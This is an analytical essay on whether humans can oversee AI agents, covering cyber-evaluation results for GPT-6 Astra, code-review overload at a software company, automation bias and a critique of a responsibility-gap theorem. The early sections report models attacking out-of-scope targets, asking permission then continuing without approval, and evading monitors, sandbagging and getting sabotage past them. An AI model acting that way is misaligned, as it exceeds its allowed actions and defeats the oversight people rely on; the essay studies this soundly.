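In its cyber evaluations, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counts a model as cheating if it takes an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve its goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model AISI tested in July tried to cheat at least occasionally, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of tests.

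On 28 September AISI reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The attacks harmed nobody because the whole environment was simulated. AISI had also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous activity, so the figures aren't estimates of how often the public product does this.

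They are still surprising, because OpenAI had found the opposite. After the Hugging Face incident, it built a simulation in which a model working on very hard tasks could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. In another test, an automated reviewer rejected an action, and Astra never tried to get around the rejection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a further simulation, based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

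| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attempts to reach forbidden infrastructure | 56% | 0% |
| AISI: completed attacks outside scope | 6.3% | 29.2% |

One possible explanation is that AISI counted completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness, so a more capable model would succeed more often even if it were no more willing to attack. Another is that Astra learned to behave well only in situations resembling the July incident. Astra might also have recognised OpenAI's tests as tests. The essay *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* treats some of the model's apparently better behaviour as a warning sign. I don't think we can tell from the published figures which explanation is right, and more than one could be true.

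Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for leaving such outside findings out of its launch announcement. Socket sells security tools, so it has an interest in the subject, but it also notes that OpenAI described outside tests of this kind in the system card, the safety document published with the model. In some of these tests, Astra asked for permission and then continued without human approval, which makes its asking of limited use as a safeguard.

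OpenAI could release Astra despite results like these because it relied on several layers of protection, and AISI had removed one of them. Its reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra are less clear. None of the three areas in the 2025 framework has a level for straying outside scope, so there was no published standard for this behaviour. But OpenAI had said that it must protect against unauthorised actions by Critical models before releasing them. If GPT-6.1 Astra was at least as capable as its predecessor, which seems likely, staying in scope was one of the safeguards it needed. On that reading, crossing the capability threshold made staying in scope a condition of release, and OpenAI withheld the model because of its results in the scope tests.

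### Is staying in scope a property of the model?

Scope-keeping is partly a property of the model. OpenAI trained Astra to respect restrictions, and different models behave differently in the same test. If it were only that, GPT-6.1 Astra would simply have failed a slightly unusual model test, and we would learn little about governability from its case.

But the same model can behave very differently in different surroundings, as OpenAI found when it repeated its tests with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Other agents can also change what a model does, as happened with the "GO" message during the Hugging Face attack, and a developer who tests one agent on its own would miss this.

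Somebody also has to define the agent's scope. AISI tests agents in cyber ranges, which it describes as simulated networks that mimic real ones. OpenAI reports that in an earlier AISI evaluation, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. AISI also gave the agents live internet access. The testers intended the agents to stay within the simulated range, but they later identified 19 incidents, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. A list of forbidden systems can't name everything on the internet, and a company that writes vague instructions for its purchasing agent will face the same difficulty with less expertise.

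As use of a model grows, violations can exceed a company's capacity to investigate them even if the violation rate stays the same. Suppose a model commits a violation once in 10,000 tasks. A company that gives it 100 tasks a day will have a case about every hundred days and can investigate it properly. At a million tasks a day, there will be about a hundred cases daily. If the staff can investigate only twenty of them, the other eighty will go uninvestigated.

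A scope test measures a model's tendency to stray in one setup. GPT-6.1 Astra's tests covered this tendency, which a capability threshold leaves out. A governability limit would also need to cover whether people can notice and correct the straying, which depends on how they use the model.

### Thresholds and limits side by side

| | Capability threshold | Governability limit |
|---|---|---|
| What testers measure | What the model can do | Whether people can observe, correct, stop and answer for the system |
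| Does deployment scale matter? | Usually not: one copy and a million copies get the same score | Yes: more copies and permissions mean more to oversee |
| Does better oversight move the line? | No, though it may count among the required safeguards | Yes: better oversight allows more copies or wider permissions |
| What crossing should trigger | Safeguards, restricted access or a halt in development | More oversight, fewer copies, narrower permissions or a pause |

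The best argument for capability thresholds is that for some harms the number of copies hardly matters. If a model can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, one copy in the wrong hands may be enough, and the office supervising the other copies can't prevent the harm. A developer can also test for this ability before anyone uses the model, but it can't test whether a hospital that hasn't yet bought the model will have enough staff to check its recommendations. Because each threshold refers to a specific harm, outsiders can run their own tests and dispute the result, as Irregular's work on Astra shows.

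However, capability thresholds can miss increases in how many copies of a model are running and how much authority they have. A model may stay below every level in OpenAI's framework while a company goes from ten copies to ten thousand, or lets them spend money without approval. The framework's criteria make this hard to fix, because OpenAI tracks only capabilities that tests can measure, and testing a model can't show whether its customers have dismissed the people who used to check its work.

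Rising capability can also reduce oversight. OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got acts of sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI stresses that the tests were deliberately hostile and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. A company might therefore need to watch Astra less than its predecessor, but if something did go wrong, the company could be less sure of seeing what happened.

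More monitoring also has drawbacks. Axios reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. When a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before it continues. This makes customers part of the oversight, and after enough false alarms some will probably approve actions without reviewing them.

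Both companies have begun to consider how people use their models. At the High cyber level, OpenAI requires protection against misaligned behaviour before "large-scale internal deployment". Anthropic goes further and calls its levels "capability or usage" thresholds. One of them covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, if they also have a moderate ability to act independently and deceive. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successor or with the evidence about its own safety.

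This threshold is probably the closest either policy comes to a governability limit, because a model can cross it when Anthropic relies on it more or gives it more access, even if its abilities stay the same. Anthropic kept the threshold in version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026. But the policy gives no figures for what counts as heavy reliance or extensive access, and crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to reduce either. The company promises to describe the systems, its monitoring and the overall risk in its published reports, and says it expects to be able to make a strong argument that sabotage will not lead to catastrophe.

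## When AI produces more than people can review: a software company's experience

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed the engineers, asking them to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The email gave one measure of progress, the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it into the product. During this review, people can catch and correct problems in code that an AI system has written.

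*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company's records show in some detail what happened to oversight as reliance on AI grew.

### How output doubled

The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. If those colleagues' output rose by 10 per cent, only a rise beyond that counted as an effect of AI. Comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would have been misleading, because the early adopters had been far more productive to begin with. The estimates cover the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, 113 of whom never adopted the tools.

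The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise had causes other than AI. The main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026, though He and colleagues are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the increase. Output changed very little when the email went out, but it rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first used AI and kept rising over the following months. Developers don't seem to have met the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

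### How review changed

The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
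| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment. The figures imply that people commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before, but that the number no person reviewed grew about ninefold, because their share rose from 11 to 32 per cent while the total volume tripled.

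Detailed review also got slower. Nine in ten pull requests with a commented human review used to get through within about 63 hours. That time peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company caught up by sending fewer changes through this kind of review, and towards the end it let some through on AI review and automatic approval. The company measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which reflected none of this. He and colleagues recommend that companies also set targets for how much code people review and how closely, and decide in advance which changes can go without human approval.

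Research on other projects has mostly found similar results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests written without AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those written with it. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted code and to 46 per cent for the rest. Reviewers seem to have paid less attention to all code, although the rate would also fall if the code got longer while the number of comments stayed the same. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI in the open-source projects it examined were closed without explicit review. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four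 of five AI agents drew more comments than those written by people. Reviewers may have paid closer attention to them, or the code may just have needed more discussion.

### Did review hold, or did it stop finding faults?

The company's records show little sign of the rise in accepted bad code that one would expect if review had become too weak. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the week after an AI-written change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. These developers seem to have been busier in general, without having much more to repair.

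Perhaps, then, review held. The AI reviewers may have caught ordinary faults and left people free to comment where it mattered. AI-written changes drew about 9 per cent more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, which is hard to square with reviewers waving them through. The merge rate fits this view too, because the share that never merged rose from 9 to 15 per cent, and reviewers who had stopped checking would presumably turn away less. (AI also makes a draft cheap to abandon, so the rise may have little to do with reviewers.)

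But the rates would also stay flat if review had stopped detecting faults. Engineers revert a change only after someone notices a fault. If fewer people read the code, faults can go unnoticed for longer, and the revert rate can fall while the number of faults rises. A security flaw or a badly organised program may take years to cause trouble. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, and say that their measures do not cover defects, incidents or how hard the code is to maintain.

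*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) gives some evidence that automated review is more than a formality. Bot-written pull requests that GitHub's Copilot Reviewer had reviewed were 21.5 per cent less likely to merge at any given time than pull requests without that review. This doesn't show that the AI reviewer found real faults, because maintainers may distrust bots' code anyway.

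The company could find out fairly easily whether its reviewers still catch faults. Engineers could plant known faults in a sample of changes and count how many the AI tools and the human reviewers each catch, or experienced developers could reread a random sample of the changes that colleagues had approved without comment. Software should be one of the easier fields in which to run such checks. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, note that programs can check much of an agent's code automatically and that errors surface quickly, while in law a qualified practitioner has to assess the work. If a software company with two years of records can't tell whether its reviewers still catch faults, a law firm will probably find it harder.

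### Requisite variety

Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, explained in general terms why a supervisor falls behind. Under his *law of requisite variety*, a regulator can keep something within bounds only if its responses are varied enough for the disturbances it faces. For example, a heater can keep a room comfortable through a variable winter but can't cool it in a heatwave.

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply the law to people supervising AI agents:

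**human variety × gain ≥ agents' variety**

The agents' variety is the range of behaviour that needs supervision, and human variety is the range that people can handle unaided. The gain is how much tools extend that human range, for example by sorting cases, summarising them or passing on only the exceptions. Telukunta and colleagues say that the condition must hold at the busiest moment, not just on average, and that an organisation should refuse to deploy agents until it does. They see it as a test of whether human oversight of the kind the EU's AI Act requires is real or only a formality.

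The law is less exact here than the formula suggests. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, also uses it to argue that an occasional audit can't govern a fleet of agents, but calls this an application, not a proof. Telukunta and colleagues give another version in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty: H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O), where A is the agents' behaviour and O is the oversight. The right-hand side is the information A and O share, which can never exceed H(O). Unlike the version with the gain, this inequality therefore holds for any oversight, even a supervisor who approves everything, so it can't show that oversight is adequate.

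In a worked example that uses actions per hour as a rough measure of variety, ten reviewers can each check 12 actions an hour, or 120 in total, while the agents take 1,200. The company needs to multiply its reviewers' capacity by ten, which it could do with an automated filter that clears nine in ten actions and sends the other 120 to the reviewers.

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful and that the filter misses 20 per cent of those:

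- The agents take 1,200 ÷ 1,000 = 1.2 harmful actions an hour.
- The filter sends 80 per cent of them, or 0.96 an hour, to a reviewer.
- The other 0.24 an hour pass without anyone seeing them.

Although the company meets the condition, a harmful action still gets through about every four hours, or roughly 2,100 times a year if the agents run nonstop. If the company doubles the number of agents and buys a filter that is twice as selective but misses the same share of harmful actions, it will still meet the condition, but twice as many harmful actions will get through. This is because the gain measures whether reviewers can keep up with what reaches them, while the amount of harm that gets through depends on the filter's miss rate and the total volume of actions.

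The reviewers' task is also hard because few of the actions they see are harmful. If the filter sends them as many actions as they can review, they see 120 an hour, of which 0.96 are harmful, or one in 125. Each reviewer sees a harmful one about every ten hours. If they mistakenly approve a quarter of the harmful actions, another 0.24 an hour get through, which doubles the total. All of this assumes that a careful reviewer can recognise harm, which may not be true when systems are more capable than their overseers.

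Counting actions one at a time can also understate the variety. Janssen gives the example of one agent that reads confidential papers about a deal and another that sends messages to a trading desk. Each action is allowed, but if information passes from the first agent to the second, the firm has a breach that no check on a single action would reveal. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. From this growth, Telukunta and colleagues derive what they call the zero-touch deployment paradox, in which the better a company gets at launching agents automatically, the sooner they outgrow an oversight system that stays the same. The pair counts assume the worst case, in which every agent can affect every other, and keeping agents apart lowers them.

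### The supervision paradox and the case for scaling checks

In *The Supervision Paradox*, Naito (2026) doubts that a larger gain can make oversight effective where mistakes have serious consequences and no machine can verify the answer. Naito argues from three premises: the law holds people liable for what AI systems do, a person can examine only so much in a day, and competition keeps pushing AI output past that amount. Once output far exceeds what people can examine, they still sign it off and take the blame, but their oversight is nominal. Naito calls these people "moral crumple zones", a term from the researcher Madeleine Elish that refers to the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

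Naito adds that working with AI makes reviewers worse. An engineer watching a boiler can compare the pressure with a fixed safe range, but someone checking a report relies on their own sense of what a sound report looks like, and reading fluent AI prose all day may shift that sense. Reviewers then catch fewer errors, so nothing prompts the organisation to slow down until a missed error causes serious damage. The proposed remedy is to limit output to what people can examine by capping how many AI-assisted cases each supervisor may approve per day, banning batch approvals, and making supervisors wait before the approval button works. Paradoxically, as AI improves, high-risk fields would have to let it work on its own less, because it would produce more and reviewers would trust it too readily.

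In the worked example, Naito's rule would cap the agents at 120 actions an hour. Telukunta and colleagues would allow 1,200, as long as the tenfold gain from tools was real. They disagree about whether tools can raise the limit on how much people can oversee. Naito says they can't, because somebody has to verify the tools' output too. But a company can test a filter without repeating all its work. It can plant a thousand harmful actions, count how many the filter misses, and rely on the result for millions of later actions, provided that the real harmful actions resemble the planted ones. The weakness of this method is that they may not resemble them. A test built from known kinds of misbehaviour might not have covered what OpenAI's agents did in July.

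Breast screening provides the best evidence that checks can scale. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard screening, with two readers per scan, or reading with AI support. AI support cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, and cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common than under standard reading. The trial could check for missed cancers because they eventually show up and doctors record them. The software company has no comparable record of the faults its reviewers missed.

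Random checks can show that a common fault is spreading, but they seldom stop a rare one. In the example, 1,080 actions an hour go unreviewed, of which 0.24 on average are harmful, or one in 4,500. If reviewers checked ten of these at random every hour, they would find a harmful one about every 450 hours.

Naito also argues that because an AI system's error rate never reaches zero, expected losses grow without limit as volume grows. The same is true of human decisions. If volume rises tenfold and the error rate falls twentyfold, total errors halve. Naito replies that error rates measured in tests may not hold in practice, and that people who work with AI may make more mistakes. Both concerns are reasonable, but only measurement can show whether they outweigh the improvement.

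The software company's figures can't show whether Naito's account is right. It predicts a long calm before a shock, so a flat revert rate is equally consistent with that account and with the view that review kept working. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and its author runs a company that sells advice on AI governance. The paper is most convincing for fields where errors stay hidden for a long time, and a cap seems sensible there until someone has measured what the filters miss.

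### How readily people follow wrong advice

The gain is worth less if reviewers show automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result.

Experiments have found very different effects. In one by Dratsch and colleagues, covered in Sánchez's review, 27 radiologists rated mammograms and were shown suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, they rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20 per cent right and the most experienced about 45 per cent.

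In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25 per cent threshold to the side the AI's estimate was on. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, or about 7 per cent of all assessments. Time pressure did not make these wrong switches more frequent, but it made the errors larger.

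These two results conflict less than they seem to. The radiologists' scores of about 20 and 45 per cent cover only the images where the advice was wrong. The 7 per cent is a share of all assessments, including many in which the AI could not have misled anyone. A company that wants to know how much harm its reviewers will let through needs the first kind of figure.

People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with members of the public. One group followed wrong AI advice at a rate of 9.0 per cent and the other at 3.9 per cent, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Either error would hurt the company in the worked example. A reviewer who trusts the agent may approve a harmful action, and one who has seen 124 false alarms may dismiss a correct warning.

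The medical review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explaining an AI's reasoning does not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes makes people trust wrong advice more. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. If that holds for code, the software company's reviewers were more likely to defer as pull requests grew longer. But most of the experiments it covers involved doctors looking at images, so the percentages may not carry over to code review.

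### Whether overseers lose their skill

Reviewers who rely on AI for long enough might also become worse at working without it. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors who examine the bowel with a camera and had begun using AI to highlight possible growths. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without the AI. Sánchez treats this as a signal but not proof, because other changes, such as a different mix of patients, might explain the drop.

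A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among the less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent after its removal. Among the experienced doctors, the shares for the three periods were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first period to the last in either group.

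This trial is better suited to the question, but it was small. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues saw. AI also made little difference to how much these doctors found, so they may not have come to depend on it. The evidence so far doesn't show that overseers generally lose their skill, but a loss big enough to matter remains possible.

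He and colleagues did not measure whether the software company's developers lost any skill. By April 2026 the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-written, so most developers would have had little practice without the tools. The company could find out much as the Norwegian researchers did, by taking the tools away for a while and checking the work.

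## A theorem on when responsibility can no longer be assigned

When a developer approves a change without reading it, the software company's records still show who approved it. The records are less useful for assigning responsibility when one AI tool wrote the change, another reviewed it and an automatic rule approved it. If the change later harms a customer, there may be nobody it would be fair to blame. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*.

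Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to prove when such a gap becomes unavoidable in their April 2026 preprint, *The Accountability Horizon*. They derive a level of AI autonomy above which no division of responsibility among people and AI agents can meet four conditions that each sound reasonable. A sound proof would be valuable because it would put a number on part of the governability limit. Their proof has serious errors, although part of its argument about feedback between people and machines holds up.

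### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. A manufacturer's manual describes how a machine will behave, and an operator who follows it takes over control and responsibility. For example, a candle's owner is responsible if it burns down a house, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

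A machine that keeps learning fits neither case. Matthias imagined an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Nobody programmed the lift to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concluded that nobody controls such a machine well enough to take responsibility for it, so society must either give up learning machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap.

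He also considered having an expert confirm every decision. His example was software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. An expert could take responsibility for each diagnosis, but a clinic with an expert available would not need the software.

The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may occur but thinks "we need not be too concerned about them", according to Champagne's *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025). Königs argues that careless or malicious manufacturers, programmers and operators remain blameworthy no matter how unpredictable their machine is, so a gap arises only when everybody took proper care. The philosopher Tigard denies that there is any gap.

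Champagne replies that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is. This settles little, because Königs could call the gap a small problem. The other reply is that nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous machine will do, so we cannot fairly call its makers careless. But this assumes a kind of autonomy close to free will, in which the machine's acts no longer depend on its makers. OpenAI's agents did not have that kind of autonomy when they attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had trained them and set their tasks. Nobody could have predicted the attack in detail, but Königs could still point to the unused monitors and missed warnings as carelessness.

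The open question is how much harm will remain once everybody has been careful, and the vagueness of the term "responsibility gap" makes it harder to answer. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and proposes splitting it into gaps in knowledge and failures of control. The lift case involves both, while the new theorem is mainly about knowledge.

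### Two kinds of autonomy and four axioms

Tibebu and Shemtaga study groups in which people and AI agents influence one another's decisions. They define four kinds of autonomy for the AI agents, but the theorem needs only two.

*Executive autonomy* is the share of an agent's actions that fall outside what its human supervisor would approve:

**executive autonomy = 1 − probability that the supervisor would approve the action**

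An action counts as approved if the supervisor would choose it more than half as often as someone picking at random would. With ten possible actions, that means more than one time in twenty.

*Epistemic autonomy* is how far an agent forms its beliefs independently of its supervisor:

**epistemic autonomy = 1 − I(agent's beliefs; supervisor's beliefs) ÷ H(agent's beliefs)**

H is again entropy, and I is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing the supervisor's beliefs reduces uncertainty about the agent's. Epistemic autonomy is 0 if the supervisor's beliefs completely reveal the agent's, and 1 if they reveal nothing about them.

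Tibebu and Shemtaga treat executive autonomy as the share of an agent's behaviour that comes from its own decisions, and epistemic autonomy as the share of those decisions that rests on beliefs nobody else can see. They call the product of the two compound autonomy. With values of 0.9 and 0.8, 72 per cent of the agent's behaviour would come from decisions based on beliefs nobody else can see.

The theorem applies only to groups with a *mixed loop*, a circle of influence that includes at least one person and one AI agent. For example, one AI agent might diagnose a patient and another might recommend a treatment. A doctor then decides what to do and updates the patient's notes, which the first agent reads before revising its diagnosis.

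Loops make it harder to separate the parties' contributions. If each of the three passes on half of any change it receives, a change of 1 comes back as 1/8, then as 1/64, and so on, adding about 0.14 in total. This extra effect exists only because all three respond to one another, so it can't be assigned to any one of them. The theorem assumes that feedback dies down in this way, so it wouldn't cover a runaway price spiral among trading agents.

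Tibebu and Shemtaga then set four axioms, or basic conditions, for dividing responsibility fairly:

- **Attributability.** A party can bear responsibility for an outcome only if its actions affected that outcome.
- **Foreseeability bound.** A party's share cannot exceed the probability it could have given the outcome in advance, knowing its own action and whatever else it knew at the time.
- **Non-vacuity.** At least one party must bear more than a trivial share.
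- **Completeness.** The shares must add up to 1.

### Deriving the threshold

Let *A* be the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents, and *n* the number of parties in the smallest mixed loop. The proof has four steps:

1. It picks an outcome that nobody outside the loop affects. By attributability, only the loop's *n* members can bear responsibility for it.
2. A lemma, or preliminary result, states that no member can foresee this outcome with a probability above 1 − *A*. The reasoning is that every member, including each AI agent, has to predict behaviour that some other agent keeps hidden.
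3. By the foreseeability bound, no member's share can then exceed 1 − *A*, so the shares cannot total more than *n*(1 − *A*).
4. Completeness requires a total of 1, so *n*(1 − *A*) must be at least 1.

Rearranging the last condition gives the threshold, which Tibebu and Shemtaga call the Accountability Horizon:

**A ≤ 1 − 1/n**

For the doctor and two AI agents, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. The table compares two levels of autonomy, assuming both AI agents are equally autonomous.

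| | More autonomous agents | Less autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Executive × epistemic autonomy | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |
| Largest share for each party | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Largest total for all three | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| Responsibility left unassigned | 0.16 | 0 |

In the first case, 16 per cent of the responsibility cannot be assigned to anyone, while in the second, the three parties can bear all of it between them. This contradiction follows entirely from the three axioms other than non-vacuity.

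These are very high levels of autonomy, because the product can exceed two-thirds only if each measure does. Both AI agents would then spend most of their time doing things the doctor would hardly ever choose, and no sensible hospital would keep them. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's hospital example, compound autonomy is only 0.175. In their trading example it is 0.621, just below the threshold, and raising it to 0.70 would leave 10 per cent of the responsibility unassigned. But they chose these values to illustrate the theorem and did not measure them in real systems.

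They also claim that transparency and audits cannot remove the shortfall while autonomy stays fixed. But anything that helps the doctor understand the agents' beliefs lowers the agents' epistemic autonomy by definition. If better explanations reduced it from 0.8 to 0.7, the product would be 0.63 and the theorem would no longer rule out full assignment, even though the agents could still take the same actions as before.

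### Does limited information mean limited foresight?

The proof depends on the lemma in step 2, which uses how much information a party has to infer how well it can foresee an outcome. That inference is invalid because people can often foresee an outcome without knowing anything about the particular agents that produce it.

Suppose the hospital's loop ends in a prescription for antibiotics in 95 per cent of cases. A doctor who knows this can expect antibiotics with 95 per cent probability, even without knowing how the AI agents are reasoning about today's patient. Yet at a compound autonomy of 0.72, the lemma would limit the doctor's foresight to 28 per cent. If the hospital's overprescribing harmed patients, the doctor could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

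Tibebu and Shemtaga's appendix includes the term that would have prevented this error. In a step leading up to the lemma, they limit a person's foresight to the outcome's base rate (how often it happens anyway) plus an amount that depends on the person's information. They drop the base rate in the next line without explanation, and their full proof of the lemma, in Appendix A.2, doesn't restore it. There, they treat the fraction of an agent's behaviour that others have information about as their chance of predicting it correctly. That would mean nobody has any foresight about a fully autonomous agent, but anyone guessing between two equally likely actions would be right half the time.

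The step from predicting an agent's action to predicting the outcome contains a second error. Suppose an AI agent picks one of 1,024 equally likely recommendations, half of which prescribe one drug and half another. Identifying the recommendation takes ten yes-or-no answers, or ten bits of information. Someone who knows only which drug the agent will prescribe has one of those bits and lacks the other 90 per cent of the information about the action. The lemma would limit this person's foresight to 10 per cent, but they can foresee the outcome perfectly if it depends only on the drug.

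One could repair the lemma by restoring the base rate. In a loop of three, each party could then bear a third of the responsibility for any outcome that all three give at least a one-in-three chance. Only rarer outcomes could leave some responsibility unassigned, but for those the axioms conflict even without AI. If a surgeon working alone performs an operation with a 2 per cent risk of death and the patient dies, the surgeon could bear at most 2 per cent of the responsibility, leaving 98 per cent unassigned. This happens because the foreseeability bound treats "foreseeable" as "probable". A driver who texts on the motorway is unlikely to kill anyone on a given trip, but we still hold the driver responsible for a death because the danger was obvious.

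Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim the converse, that responsibility is always assignable below the threshold. But the 0.36 in the table is only an upper limit. If each party could foresee the outcome with probability 0.1, the three could bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility between them. To rule this out, they assume that the parties' foresight adds up to at least 1. Their argument for this doesn't rely on autonomy being low, so it should also apply above the threshold, where the lemma puts the total below 1. The two halves of the theorem therefore contradict each other.

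### Why larger loops raise the threshold

The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two, 0.667 for three and 0.9 for ten. Each new member adds 1 − *A* to the total responsibility the group can bear. At a compound autonomy of 0.72, two parties can bear at most 0.56, three 0.84 and four 1.12.

Under the lemma, the hospital could apparently solve its problem by adding a clerk to the loop, even though nobody would understand the treatment any better and the four members might well find it easier to blame one another. This is because the lemma gives each member the same limit whatever the loop's length. In reality, foresight would probably fall as the loop grew, since each member would have to predict more steps that depend on other members' hidden behaviour.

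Non-vacuity partly solves this problem. If at least one party must bear 0.3 of the responsibility, the threshold can never exceed 0.7, however large the loop is. But Tibebu and Shemtaga let each institution choose the minimum share, so the limit for large loops could depend more on that choice than on anything about the AI.

Investigators would probably first question the company that trained the agents and the managers who bought them, but the proof also leaves them out because it counts only members of the loop. According to the appendix, some outcomes depend only on the loop's members, because an outsider's actions do not change how the members make decisions. However, outsiders can change what the members have to work with. If a manager cuts the budget for scans, the diagnostic agent sees fewer scans and may reach a different diagnosis, even though it works as before.

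### Synthetic cases and real measurements

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the threshold on 3,000 randomly generated groups, each with five people and five AI agents. No group below the threshold had unassigned responsibility, and every group above it that had a mixed loop did.

But the program calculated the unassigned part of responsibility in each group with the formula 1 − *n*(1 − *A*), rather than searching for a fair division. The formula is positive exactly when *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, so any random numbers would have given this result. The paper acknowledges that the experiments establish only the model's internal consistency. A more useful simulation would have let the agents act, worked out how well each party could foresee the outcome, and compared that with the lemma's limit. A case like the antibiotics example would then have exposed the error.

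Even if the proof were repaired, a hospital would struggle to measure its agents' autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest estimating executive autonomy from records of what supervisors approved and rejected. At the software company, reviewers came to approve about twice as many changes without comment. Records like these would make the AI tools look less autonomous, because when a supervisor approves everything, no action counts as one they would reject. In the proof, executive autonomy also has a second meaning, the weight of the agent's own policy in its decisions. An agent that decided everything for itself but always chose what the doctor would have chosen would have full autonomy in this second sense and none in the first.

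The suggested way to measure epistemic autonomy is to compare the agent's and the supervisor's predictions of the same events. This measures disagreement, which differs from independence. If an agent always rates a risk ten points higher than the supervising doctor does, they disagree every time, but anyone who knows the doctor's estimate can work out the agent's exactly. Conversely, a doctor and an agent who both read a scan carefully may agree even though neither influenced the other.

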